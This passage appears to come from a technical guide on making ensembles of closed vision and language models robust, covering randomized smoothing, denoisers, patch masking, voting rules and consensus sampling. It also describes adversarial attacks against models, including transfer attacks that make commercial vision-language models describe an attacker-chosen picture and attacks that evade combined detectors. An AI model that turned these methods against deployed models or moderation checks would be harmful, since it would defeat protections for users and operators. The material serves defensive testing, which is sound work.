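The proof assumes nothing about f, which can have any architecture and even answer at random. Smoothing therefore works with language models whose temperature the customer can't lower. If the vendor rounds or resizes pictures before classifying them, those steps count as part of f. Cohen and colleagues also proved that someone who knows only p cannot certify a larger radius.

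Nobody can observe p exactly, so the engineer estimates it:

1. Send about 100 noisy copies and note the commonest label.
2. Send n new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound for p, which has at most a small chance α of exceeding the true share.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula and return the label and radius. Otherwise abstain.

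If 900 of 1,000 copies get the label panda and α is 0.001, the lower bound is about 0.87 and the certified radius is about 0.55.

The formula assumes that all the other answers could go to a single rival label. A fuller version, R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), uses an upper bound q on the strongest rival's share, which helps when a service chooses among many labels. If "panda" gets at least 45% of the answers and no other label gets more than 10%, the simple formula certifies nothing, but the fuller one gives a radius of 0.29 at σ = 0.5.

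If a member returns scores, the engineer can average them instead of counting labels, but this can weaken the certificate. With the statistical bound that *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* uses for averages, 1,000 perfect scores give a lower bound of only about 0.94 on the average score, whereas 1,000 unanimous labels give a lower bound of 0.993 on that label's share.

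### What the queries cost

Even if a member gives every noisy copy the same label, a finite sample can't prove that p is 1. The best provable bound after n unanimous answers is α^(1/n), which gives these radii for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001:

| Unanimous answers | Lower bound for p | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

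Querying each member with 100,000 copies of a photograph instead of 1,000 raises the certified radius from 1.23 to 1.91. If each call costs a tenth of a cent and the ensemble has five members, the cost per photograph rises from $5 to $500.

Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds on a single graphics card to certify one ImageNet photograph using 100,000 copies. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet photographs this way at more than 1,500 hours of computing on such cards.

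An ensemble with a fixed radius can use far fewer queries, because it only has to test whether R exceeds ε. For ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the lower bound has to exceed Φ(1), or about 0.841. Forty unanimous answers are enough, as are 95 matching answers out of 100. The engineer must fix the number of copies in advance, because sending copies until the test succeeds produces too many false certificates. Special sequential tests do allow early stopping.

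If each of five members' certificates has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 0.5%. Reducing α to 0.0002 (0.02%) for each member brings the total back to at most 0.1%, and lowers the radius for 1,000 unanimous answers only from 1.23 to 1.19.

These probabilities apply each time someone submits a photograph. If an attacker submits the same photograph 1,000 times and gets new noise each time, the chance of at least one false certificate from a given member could be up to 63%. The system should therefore limit repeated attempts or use a much smaller α. Hu and colleagues argue that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security requires an absolute guarantee.

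The ensemble must also estimate the majority label again at the attacked input x′. If the attacker has moved the input almost as far as the certified radius, the correct label may have barely more than half the answers there, and a small sample may give the wrong label or force an abstention. The engineer can prevent this by certifying a radius larger than ε. If R is 1.23 and ε is 0.5, the correct label keeps at least 93% of the answers everywhere in the ball, so 100 copies will almost certainly identify it.

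### Cleaning the noisy copies

Most models do badly on noisy photographs because they learned from clean ones. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports a CRA of only 4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 after smoothing. Cohen and colleagues avoided this by training their networks on noisy photographs, but a customer can't retrain a closed model.

Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser, a separate network that removes the noise from each copy, in front of the model. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the model together can be treated as f. The denoiser only has to remove noise that the defender added, whereas earlier defences tried to remove the attacker's own changes. Stronger attacks broke many of those defences.

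A denoiser can learn either to reproduce the original pixels or to preserve the classifier's label. Preserving the label works better, but training for it requires the classifier's gradients. For closed models, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser with publicly available classifiers as surrogates. The table gives the resulting CRA.

| Model and radius | No denoiser | Denoiser trained with surrogates | Denoiser trained with the model itself | Model trained on noise |
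|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 32% | 48% | 50% | 62% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 7% | 45% | 56% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 3% | 20% | 41% | 45% |

On ImageNet, the surrogates' gradients worked almost as well as the model's own. But these surrogates were smaller versions of the same architecture, and a vendor's model may be less similar to its surrogates. On CIFAR-10, where the surrogates were 14 networks of many types, the CRA at a radius of 0.5 was half as high as with the model's own gradients.

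Salman and colleagues also tested four commercial services: Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition and Clarifai. They sent each service 100 noisy copies of each of 100 ImageNet photographs, at σ = 0.25, and used only the top label from each response. On all four services, smoothing certified more photographs with a denoiser than without one. The denoisers trained with surrogates generally did best.

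Query access is therefore enough to certify a real service, but only on a small scale. With 100 copies at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, even unanimous answers certify a radius of only about 0.38. Salman and colleagues kept to 100 copies because of their budget, but found that 1,000 copies certified more on Azure.

### Training a denoiser through queries alone

Sometimes no suitable surrogate exists, for instance when a closed medical model does a task that no public model does. Zhang, Yao and colleagues therefore trained a denoiser using only the answers of the model they wanted to defend. As described earlier, they estimated the model's gradients from queries, a method called zeroth-order optimisation.

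On CIFAR-10, a full estimate would take about 3,000 queries for every training image at each step. Zhang and colleagues first tried 192 random directions instead, but the estimates were too noisy. The defended model had an ordinary accuracy of 44.81% and a CRA of 5.06% at a radius of 0.5.

Adding an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture and rebuild it, raised ordinary accuracy to 72.23% and CRA to 35.50%. The encoder reduces the denoised picture to 192 numbers, and the decoder turns these back into a picture for the closed model. Because only these 192 numbers can vary, 192 queries are enough to test each one separately.

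This was better than the 30.22% Zhang and colleagues obtained by running Salman and colleagues' method with true gradients. The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, since Salman and colleagues reported 41% at that radius, using the best noise level for each radius. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder also smooths the classifier, which might explain why their method can beat one with more access to the model.

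The training would cost about $5.8 million on a paid service that charged a tenth of a cent per query. Zhang and colleagues went through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs 600 times, with 192 queries per photograph each time, for a total of about 5.8 billion queries. One pass took about 29 minutes on their own graphics card, compared with one minute using true gradients, so 600 passes would take about 12 days.

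The method also appears to need scores, because its training objective compares class probabilities and gradient estimates rarely work with labels alone. It therefore suits an organisation that runs a closed model on its own computers and can read the scores, but not a customer who pays for each label.

### Ready-made diffusion denoisers

An engineer may not need to train a denoiser. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to remove noise of many strengths from pictures. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a publicly available diffusion model in front of a publicly available classifier without training either further.

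A diffusion model learns from mixtures of the form √w·picture + √(1 − w)·noise, with w between 0 and 1. For noise of strength σ on the model's own scale, the matching mixture has w = 1/(1 + σ²). The program adds the noise, multiplies the result by √w, runs the denoiser once and sends the cleaned picture to the classifier.

On ImageNet, with 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph, this method reached a CRA of 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier result. Part of the gain came from a strong classifier, which correctly labelled 88.6% of clean photographs. On CIFAR-10, the same denoiser gave a CRA of 63.0% with a stronger classifier and 55.7% with a weaker one.

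The method does less well at large radii. Its CRA on ImageNet falls to 54.3% at a radius of 1.0 and 13.1% at 3.0, where several specially trained models do better. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is very heavy, the diffusion model adds details that were not in the original image, and that these details sometimes belong to another class. For the same reason, one denoising step worked better than the usual long series, which produced sharper but less faithful images.

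The main advantage for a query-access ensemble is that the classifier only has to return labels. The denoiser runs on the defender's computers, so using a better or slower one doesn't increase what the vendor charges. All the members can share one denoiser. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser and classifier together processed 825 images a second on one A100 GPU, so 100,000 copies took about two minutes.

Other repairs require access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only send queries can't use them. In *Certifying Adapters*, Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024) add a small trained module whose output corrects the classifier's internal features. They report a CRA of 75.0% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, against 62.8% for the best denoising method in their comparison.

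### Smoothing for large models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to reduce the number of queries. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number is enough with little loss. This is plausible when the answers are not unanimous. If the true share of the most common answer is 80% and σ is 0.5, 100,000 copies certify a radius of about 0.41 and 1,000 copies about 0.35, which is about 15% smaller. When the answers are unanimous, the same reduction in copies shrinks the radius by about 35%.

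Seferis and colleagues also extend smoothing to models that answer in sentences. They use a second language model as a judge, which compares each new answer with the earlier ones and groups those with the same meaning. Counting identical sentences would be useless, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. In content moderation, the judge sorts answers into harmful and harmless, and for a robot, it matches each answer to a command from a fixed list. They add noise only to the picture, so the certificate does not cover changes to the text of the question.

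The judge can make mistakes. Seferis and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid if the judge errs less than half the time, but they assume that it errs equally often in both directions. Suppose only 45% of the answers are harmless, and the judge passes 20% of the harmful ones but never rejects a harmless one. It will then count 56% as harmless. The certificate still correctly describes what the judge will decide, but most of the answers are harmful.

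Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the queries with a test that takes much less computation. They set a threshold by running full smoothing on 200 to 500 unlabelled photographs. For each new photograph, the program adds noise once and approves the label if its score is above the threshold. Finding the majority label takes another 50 queries.

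On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, this reduced the number of queries per photograph from 2,000 to 51, but CRA fell from 56.08% to 48.53%. Another version runs full smoothing whenever the quick test fails. It certifies about as many photographs as full smoothing alone, but needs 829 queries per photograph on average. Fewer queries are saved at larger radii because fewer photographs pass the quick test.

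The test that needs less computation has a weaker guarantee. On average, it approves at most 5% of photographs despite an attacker having changed the label. The rate may be higher for some classes, and an attacker who can choose which photographs to alter might concentrate on those. If five members each have a limit of 5%, the chance that at least one approval is false could be as high as 25%, so an ensemble shouldn't treat these approvals as sound certificates. The test also needs a class score, which some services don't return.

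*RRISE* takes a related approach, training a network to predict how the noisy answers would be distributed. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by replacing the model near each input with a linear approximation. The approximation seems to require the model's gradients, so it would not help a customer who gets only labels.

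For a closed service that returns only labels, the practical method in 2026 is therefore still to count the labels it gives to noisy copies of the input, as Cohen and colleagues did, after cleaning each copy with a ready-made denoiser. An engineer can choose a modest radius to keep the number of copies low. But Zargarbashi and colleagues found that reducing the copies to a manageable number on ImageNet lost too many certificates, so the answers for many photographs must fall short of the near-unanimity that small samples require.

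### Hiding most of the photograph

Masking instead limits how many of the model's answers an attacker can change. Suppose an engineer divides a photograph's pixels into 25 groups and makes 25 copies, each showing one group with the rest grey. Each pixel appears in only one copy, so an attacker who changes k pixels can alter the model's answers on at most k copies, however large the changes are.

Suppose 18 of the answers are panda, 5 are gibbon and 2 are something else. Changing an answer from panda to gibbon reduces panda's lead by two, so panda still leads 12 to 11 after six changes, but gibbon leads 12 to 11 after seven. Changing any six pixels therefore cannot change the label. In general, the label is safe against changes to any k pixels when its lead is greater than 2k.

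This certificate takes 25 queries and has no failure probability, as long as the member always gives the same answer to the same copy. However, the member must recognise a panda from 4% of its pixels, which is difficult. Showing more pixels in each copy makes this easier but weakens the guarantee. If every pixel appears in three copies, k changed pixels can alter up to 3k answers, so the lead must be greater than 6k. A vote of 18 to 5 then withstands only two changed pixels.

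Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, feature partition aggregation, avoids this difficulty by training each model on its own group of pixels. This requires training the models, which a customer of a closed service can't do. But the resulting set of models can be one member of a larger ensemble, provided the other members are certified against the same kind of change.

The groups have to suit the attack. A sticker or other solid patch will touch nearly all of them if each is made of pixels scattered across the photograph. If the groups are the 25 tiles of a five-by-five grid, a patch no wider or taller than a tile can touch at most four. The lead then has to be greater than 8, so a vote of 18 to 5 is safe. Levine and Feizi proposed a similar defence in 2020 that shows the model one narrow vertical band at a time, and they too trained their classifier on the partial pictures.

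### Hiding only the patch

PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) hides only a small part of the photograph, which makes it much better suited to closed models. The engineer chooses a set of masks, for example 36, so that at least one completely covers a patch of the chosen size wherever it appears.

To certify a photograph, the engineer queries the member on every copy with one mask and every copy with two. With 36 masks, that makes 36 + 630 = 666 queries, or about 67 cents at a tenth of a cent each. If every copy gets the same label y, the certificate is 1. For each photograph it receives, the system finds a label as follows:

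1. Query the copies with one mask. If they all get the same label, return it.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label is in the minority and add every other mask in turn. If its label never changes, return that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label from step 1.

Suppose the photograph has a certificate for y and an attacker then adds a patch. One of the masks, M, covers the patch completely, so the copy with mask M is the same as it would be without the attack and gets the label y. Therefore, if all the copies in step 1 get the same label, that label must be y.

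If the labels disagree, a wrong minority label can't pass step 2, because adding M hides the patch and changes the label back to y. If y is in the minority, the copy with mask M passes, because the patch stays hidden whatever the second mask is. If no label passes, y must have been the majority label. The system returns y in every case.

On ImageNet, against a square patch covering 2% of the photograph, PatchCleanser reached an ordinary accuracy of 83.9% and a CRA of 62.1%. It can work with any image classifier that returns labels. The classifier only has to recognise a photograph with two areas masked, and training on masked pictures helps it do this.

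Neither form of masking helps when the attacker may change every pixel, because even a tiny change then reaches all 25 groups and no small mask covers it.

Smoothing has the opposite weakness, as its certificates don't cover large changes to even a few pixels. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, an ℓ2 distance of √3, or about 1.73. The radius of 1.91 from 100,000 unanimous answers covers one such change but not two. A patch covering 2% of a 224 × 224 photograph contains about 1,000 pixels and can move the input by about 55.

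### Choosing a method

The likely attack narrows the choice more than anything else.

| What the attacker can change | Method | Queries per member and photograph | What the member must recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, slightly | Smoothing with a denoiser | About 200 for a modest radius, up to 100,000 for a large one | Photographs cleaned of heavy noise |
| A few pixels, by any amount | Separate groups of pixels | One per group, for example 25 | A small part of the photograph, which usually requires special training |
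| One patch, by any amount | PatchCleanser | 666 with 36 masks | Photographs with two holes |

The ensemble can't add certificates for different attacks together. If two members have certificates against noise-like changes and a third has one against patches, only the third member's vote is certified against a patch attack.

For smoothing, it also matters whether the attacker's limit is an ℓ2 or an ℓ∞ radius. An ℓ2 radius of 1.91 covers an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, but only about 1.25/255 on a 224 × 224 photograph, which has 49 times as many colour values.

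Before running full certification, the engineer can test each member on about a hundred typical photographs, with 100 denoised copies of each. If a member labels about 80% of the copies correctly at σ = 0.5, even unlimited queries could not certify a radius above about 0.42, and a larger radius would require a better denoiser or a different member. If it labels nearly all the copies correctly, extra queries will increase the radius. For patches, the engineer can run a shorter trial on a few dozen of the 630 two-mask copies of each photograph, because a single wrong answer rules out a certificate for the correct label.

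## Voting without certificates, and how to test it

Most ensembles of commercial models have no certificates to count. The members return labels, or sometimes scores, and the ensemble either returns the majority label or raises an alarm when the members disagree. Both rules depend on the assumption that one altered input will rarely fool most of the members at once. Experiments support this assumption for some networks that had already been trained to resist attack, but the evidence on today's commercial models is mostly against it.

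### Why joint failures matter

Suppose an attacker alters 100 photographs, sends each one to three members and fools each member on 20 of them. As with ordinary mistakes, the vote's result depends on how these failures overlap. The majority is wrong on 10.4% of photographs if the failures are independent and on 20% if they always coincide. Two more extreme patterns are possible:

| How the failures fall | No member wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
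|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same photograph | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Independently | 51.2% | 38.4% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| Always on the same photographs | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Always in pairs | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

In the last row, the vote does worse than every one of its members. The members' average accuracy is 80% in all four rows, so an engineer who knows only that figure can't tell whether the vote will fail never or almost a third of the time. (The table counts the majority as wrong when at least two members are wrong. If those two return different wrong labels, the result depends on how the ensemble handles ties.)

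An alarm that sounds at any disagreement is harder to get past, because the attacker has to make all three members return the same wrong label. That happens on at most 0.8% of photographs if the failures are independent, but on up to 20% if they coincide. However, the alarm will also sound on some ordinary photographs. If each member is right on 95% of them and the members err independently, at least one will make a mistake on about 14%, which will probably set off the alarm. An attacker can also trigger it on purpose by fooling a single member, which works on nearly half the photographs if the failures are independent. That could overwhelm the people who review the alarms.

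These figures describe one fixed set of altered photographs. An attacker who knows the voting rule can search for changes that fool two members together, and may succeed more often than the table shows. The figures are upper limits only if 20% is each member's true vulnerability, meaning the share of photographs that have any adversarial example within the radius. The majority can then fail only on photographs for which at least two members are vulnerable.

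### Where voting has helped

In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) tested voting among CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial examples. Their main ensemble had three networks, each trained by a different method (PGD, TRADES and MART). Under the strongest attacks they tried, at an ℓ∞ radius of about 8/255, the individual networks had ERAs of 46.94%, 54.08% and 54.86%, and the majority vote had an ERA of 57.32%.

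Most of this gain came from mixing the training methods. Three TRADES networks that differed only in their random starting points reached 54.9% together. Replacing one of them with a PGD network raised the figure to 56.03%, even though the PGD network was about seven points weaker on its own.

Adding up the members' scores worked much less well than voting, with an ERA of 51.9%. Most of the altered photographs that beat the summed scores fooled only the PGD network, but its wrong scores were large enough to outweigh those of the two correct members. Voting prevents this by counting each member equally, however confident it is. It also needs only labels, so an engineer whose vendors return nothing else can still use it.

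Devvrit and colleagues also searched a pool of seven networks for the best three-member ensemble. Attacking all 35 possible ensembles is slow, so they attacked each network separately and counted how many altered photographs at least two members of each trio still labelled correctly. This quick score agreed only moderately with the full tests, but in each of three runs the best trio was among the three with the highest scores. That trio had an ERA of 59.84%, compared with 57.6% for its strongest member. Gains of two or three points are modest, and since ERA is an upper bound, a better attack could remove them.

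*ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) used many weak classifiers instead of a few strong ones, with 72 for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Each classifier first transforms the picture in a different way, for example by rotating, shifting or compressing it. An attacker's changes may survive some of these transformations, but Meng and colleagues expected most of the transformations to disrupt the attack.

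The ensembles often did better than established methods against attackers who knew nothing about the defence. When the attacker had full knowledge of it, the error rate was only 10% to 20% lower than for an undefended model, and no lower at all in the mildest attack setting. This attacker used only the one-step method from the panda example. Later attacks take many steps and usually succeed more often, so even this small gain is doubtful.

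Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, tried to keep the attacker from knowing what each member does. Every member is a two-way classifier that learns a secret random split of the labels. One might separate pandas, cars and ships from everything else, while another separates pandas and dogs from the rest. Each label therefore has its own pattern of expected answers. The ensemble returns the label whose pattern is closest to the members' actual answers, and abstains if none is close enough.

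Suppose there are 100 members and the ensemble accepts a label only if fewer than 10 answers differ from that label's pattern. The patterns for panda and gibbon differ in about 50 places. If the answers for a photograph match the panda pattern exactly, an attacker must flip at least 41 of those 50 answers to get the label gibbon. Flipping 20 would only make the ensemble abstain.

Shi and colleagues prove that this is hard to attack, assuming that whatever change the attacker chooses, a meaningful share of the possible random splits would produce a member that resists it. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this assumption but don't prove it. The theorem covers only an attacker who sends all the queries in one batch, before seeing any answers, so it doesn't apply to the many attacks that choose each query based on the last answer. The engineer must also train the members and keep the splits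 secret, so the method can't combine finished models from vendors.

### Combined defences that an informed attacker beat

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combined defences with full knowledge of how each one worked. They found adversarial examples against two of the defences for every image they tried. Fooling the third required only slightly larger changes to the image than fooling an undefended network.

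Feature squeezing, one of the three, runs the same classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the picture as a possible attack if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues produced altered pictures with an average disagreement score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for unaltered pictures, so the method would have been more likely to flag an ordinary photograph than an attack.

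Another defence combined a general digit classifier with specialists, each trained on only some of the ten digits. Its designers expected that an attacker could not fool them all at once. Warren He and colleagues chose a random wrong label for each image, then altered the image so that the general classifier and every specialist that could return that label did so. The alterations were about 81% larger than those needed to fool a single network, but still small. An ensemble's members can therefore all agree on a wrong label, and a detector that relies on disagreement will miss the attack.

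For the last test, He and colleagues combined three detectors that different research groups had designed separately, and rejected a picture if any one of them flagged it. The ℓ2 change needed to fool the CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 0.11 to 0.18 (about 46/255), which people still can't see. Pictures made to evade one detector often evaded another too, though the rate depended strongly on which came first:

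| Picture made to evade | Also evades Gong and colleagues' detector | Also evades Metzen and colleagues' | Also evades Feinman and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues' detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen and colleagues' detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman and colleagues' detector | 21% | 18% | – |

An engineer who tested only the bottom row might have concluded that the detectors failed almost separately, but the attacker can start from a different row.

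The results of Devvrit and colleagues are compatible with those of He and colleagues. Devvrit's group combined networks that each withstood attack on about half of all photographs, while He's group combined parts that an informed attacker could already beat with very small changes. An ensemble of commercial models could resemble either case, so the engineer needs to know how robust each member is before expecting the vote to help.

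### Choosing a member at random

Some ensembles pick one member at random for each query instead of taking a vote. This takes no more compute than running a single model, and early tests suggested that it made attacks much harder. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that those tests were misleading.

The usual test moves the input along the average of the members' gradients, which may miss the directions that fool individual members. Suppose an input is a point on a map. Member 1 changes its label if the point moves one unit east, member 2 changes its label if the point moves one unit north, and the attacker can move the point up to 1.2 units. The average direction is north-east, and moving 1.2 units that way takes the point only 0.85 units east and 0.85 units north. Neither member changes its label, so the ensemble appears robust. But moving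 the point 1.2 units straight east would fool member 1, and the attack would succeed half the time because member 1 answers half the queries.

Dbouk and Shanbhag built an attack that avoids this mistake. On CIFAR-10, random pairs of networks had seemed about 15% more robust than a single network trained on adversarial examples. Under the new attack, the pairs were less robust than the single network for all five network designs compared.

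An attacker who can resubmit the same altered photograph does even better. If the photograph fools one of two members, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. A fixed majority vote with consistent members would return the same answer all five times.

*Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea as a game between attacker and defender. In each round the defender picks a model at random, and the attacker sees that model's gradient and takes one step. The table shows how many rounds the attacker needed on average.

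| Models the defender picks from | Rounds until the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| One ordinary ResNet-18 | 2.28 |
| One ResNet-18 trained on adversarial examples | 8.44 |
| Both of these | 5.66 |
| Three different networks, all trained on adversarial examples | 9.72 |

When the defence chose among three resistant networks, the attacker needed only about one more round than against a single one. Adding an undefended network weakened the defence, because the attacker wins as soon as any chosen model fails. In a majority vote, the attacker needs a second model to fail too, which helps explain why Devvrit and colleagues could gain from a weaker member.

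Ahmed and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the attacker always wins. They averaged the number of rounds over successful attacks only, and their resistant ResNet-18 on its own withstood a ten-step attack on 51.59% of photographs. They attribute the attacker's success to the members' gradients pointing in nearly the same direction. This is plausible, but they measured the gradients' alignment on only one photograph in each test.

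### Whether today's models fail together

Most of the recent evidence concerns ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different vendors. An engineer who takes the best model from each vendor may therefore be choosing the models most likely to make the same mistakes.

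Several copies of one model add very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten copies of the same model forecast the answers to 50 questions. Their errors had a correlation ρ of about 0.68. A standard formula puts the value of N equally correlated forecasters at

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is about 1.4 for these ten. However many copies the engineer adds, the figure never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 1.5. The formula applies to averaged forecasts, but a majority vote among near-copies has much the same problem.

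*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes are the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had learned nothing in common.

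Many models also get the same hard questions wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree more than expected can change drastically with the statistical baseline and the choice of models. This matters for explaining why models agree. But a vote fails whenever most members are wrong together, whatever the reason, so the engineer can count joint failures on the inputs that the ensemble will face.

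*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to find more varied ensemble members using only query access. Tieman and Markou collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then compared the models' answers using a file-compression program. If compressing two models' answers together saves a lot of space, the answers share many patterns. They corrected for how often each character occurs, so that the measure reflects the order of the text.

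Tieman and Markou then gave the models ten sets of questions with known answers. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 is the maximum, the tendency to give the same wrong answer averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not help, since the corresponding figures were 0.141 and 0.139. Compression therefore gives some guidance, but the overall relationship was weak, and even the least similar pairs gave the same wrong answer more often than chance. They did not test adversarial examples.

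The best evidence on commercial models comes from attacks that transfer from public models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 100 photographs to make a model describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. They calculated the changes on four public image networks, without access to the commercial models' gradients. At an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 60% of photographs against GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

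Zhao and colleagues report how often each model was fooled, but not how often the same photograph fooled several models. If each model saw the same 100 photographs, as the set-up suggests, the individual rates still give a minimum for these joint failures. The three models failed 218 times in total. If only 58 photographs had fooled two or more models, there could have been at most 58 × 3 + 42 = 216 failures, so at least 59 photographs must have done so. At best, a majority vote of the three models would have been about as vulnerable as GPT-6 Astra alone.

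Adding models from other vendors can make an ensemble less robust. In a separate run that compared attack settings, the strongest attack succeeded on 69% of photographs against GPT-6 Astra and on all of them against both Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A majority vote among these three models, each from a different vendor, would have failed on every photograph, because the two weaker models would have outvoted GPT-6 Astra on the ones it got right.

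The attack's success rate depends heavily on the radius. At 8/255, it succeeded on 44% to 51% of photographs against the GPT-6 models but on 98% against Grok 4.7. At 4/255, no attack in the comparison exceeded 20% against the GPT-6 models. These rates count an attack as successful if a judging model found the description close enough to the attacker's picture. When the description had to match every keyword that people had chosen for that picture, the rates at 16/255 fell to 20% for GPT-6 Astra, 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Models that choose from a fixed list of labels could do better or worse.

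*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also finds that simple transfer attacks are less effective against commercial models than against open ones. Attackers can compensate by using several public models together and varying the input while they calculate the adversarial changes.

None of these attacks targeted an ensemble. Nobody seems to have published a test in which an attacker who knows the voting rule attacks several vendors' models together through their APIs. Such an attacker could still use the methods above, so the existing results probably understate the danger.

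### Consensus sampling for generated text

Two language models rarely write exactly the same answer, so an ensemble can't simply count votes on their text. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that comes with a proof. The engineer has k models and chooses a number s, the number of them that are probably safe, without having to know which. For each prompt, the program works as follows:

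1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write a response.
2. Ask every model how likely it would have been to write that response.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the response with that probability.
4. If the response fails, start again. After R failures, abstain.

In any one round, the chance of returning a particular response is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This can't exceed the average over any group of s models, including the safest group. The total risk of a harmful response is therefore at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. Suppose there are three models, s is 2, and one model would write a certain harmful response 30% of the time while the other two would each write it 0.01% of the time. The program would then return it in a given round only 0.01% of the time.

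The guarantee is useful only if at least s models are safe on the prompt. An adversarial prompt that corrupts two of the three models removes the protection, so joint failures matter here as much as in a vote. The safe models must also be fairly likely to write some of the same responses, or the program will keep abstaining. Every model also has to return the probability of a text that another model wrote. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return log probabilities, so it couldn't be used.

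### How to test a voting ensemble

Before the test, the engineer should write down the exact voting rule, including how it handles ties and missing answers, as well as the norm, the radius and the version of every member. The engineer should also test the best single member against equally strong attacks, because without that comparison nobody can tell whether the ensemble was worth building.

The tester should record every member's answer to each altered input and count how often one, two or more members fail on the same input. If the ensemble uses an alarm, the important count is how often all the members return the same wrong label. The tester should also measure how often the alarm sounds on ordinary inputs and how easily an attacker can set it off.

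The attack has to target the ensemble's final answer, and the tester should use everything they know about the rule. A vote has no useful gradient, because it changes only when some member changes its label, so attackers need a substitute. The choice of substitute greatly affected the results for Devvrit and colleagues' vote of three:

| What the attack works on | ERA of the same vote |
|---|---|
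| The sum of the members' scores | 65.22% |
| The ensemble's labels alone, without gradients | 62.57% |
| Two members at a time | 60.59% |
| Whichever correct member is weakest at each step | 57.32% |

Stopping at the first attack would have overstated the vote's robustness by at least 7.9 points. The label-only attack, which covered about 2,500 photographs, overstated it by about five points. Anyone testing closed models through an API can't run the last attack in the table, and should expect the true figure to be lower than the one they measure.

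When testers can't see inside the ensemble's members, they can start with pictures that fool public models. They can also train a stand-in model on the ensemble's answers, attack the stand-in and try the results on the ensemble. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) used this approach on nine defences, three of which combined several models. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% compared with undefended networks. Mahmood and colleagues recommend testing with and without gradients, even when the tester has full access, because some defences stop gradient-based attacks merely by hiding the gradient and remain vulnerable to attacks that don't need it.

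Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, improve on the stand-in approach. After each failed attempt, their program adds the failed picture and its label to the stand-in's training data and searches a smaller region. They prove that this finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds if the stand-in meets certain conditions, such as reproducing the target's label with some confidence on every picture collected so far. If the target is locally robust, there is no adversarial example to find, so at least one condition must fail. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't prove that the ensemble is robust.

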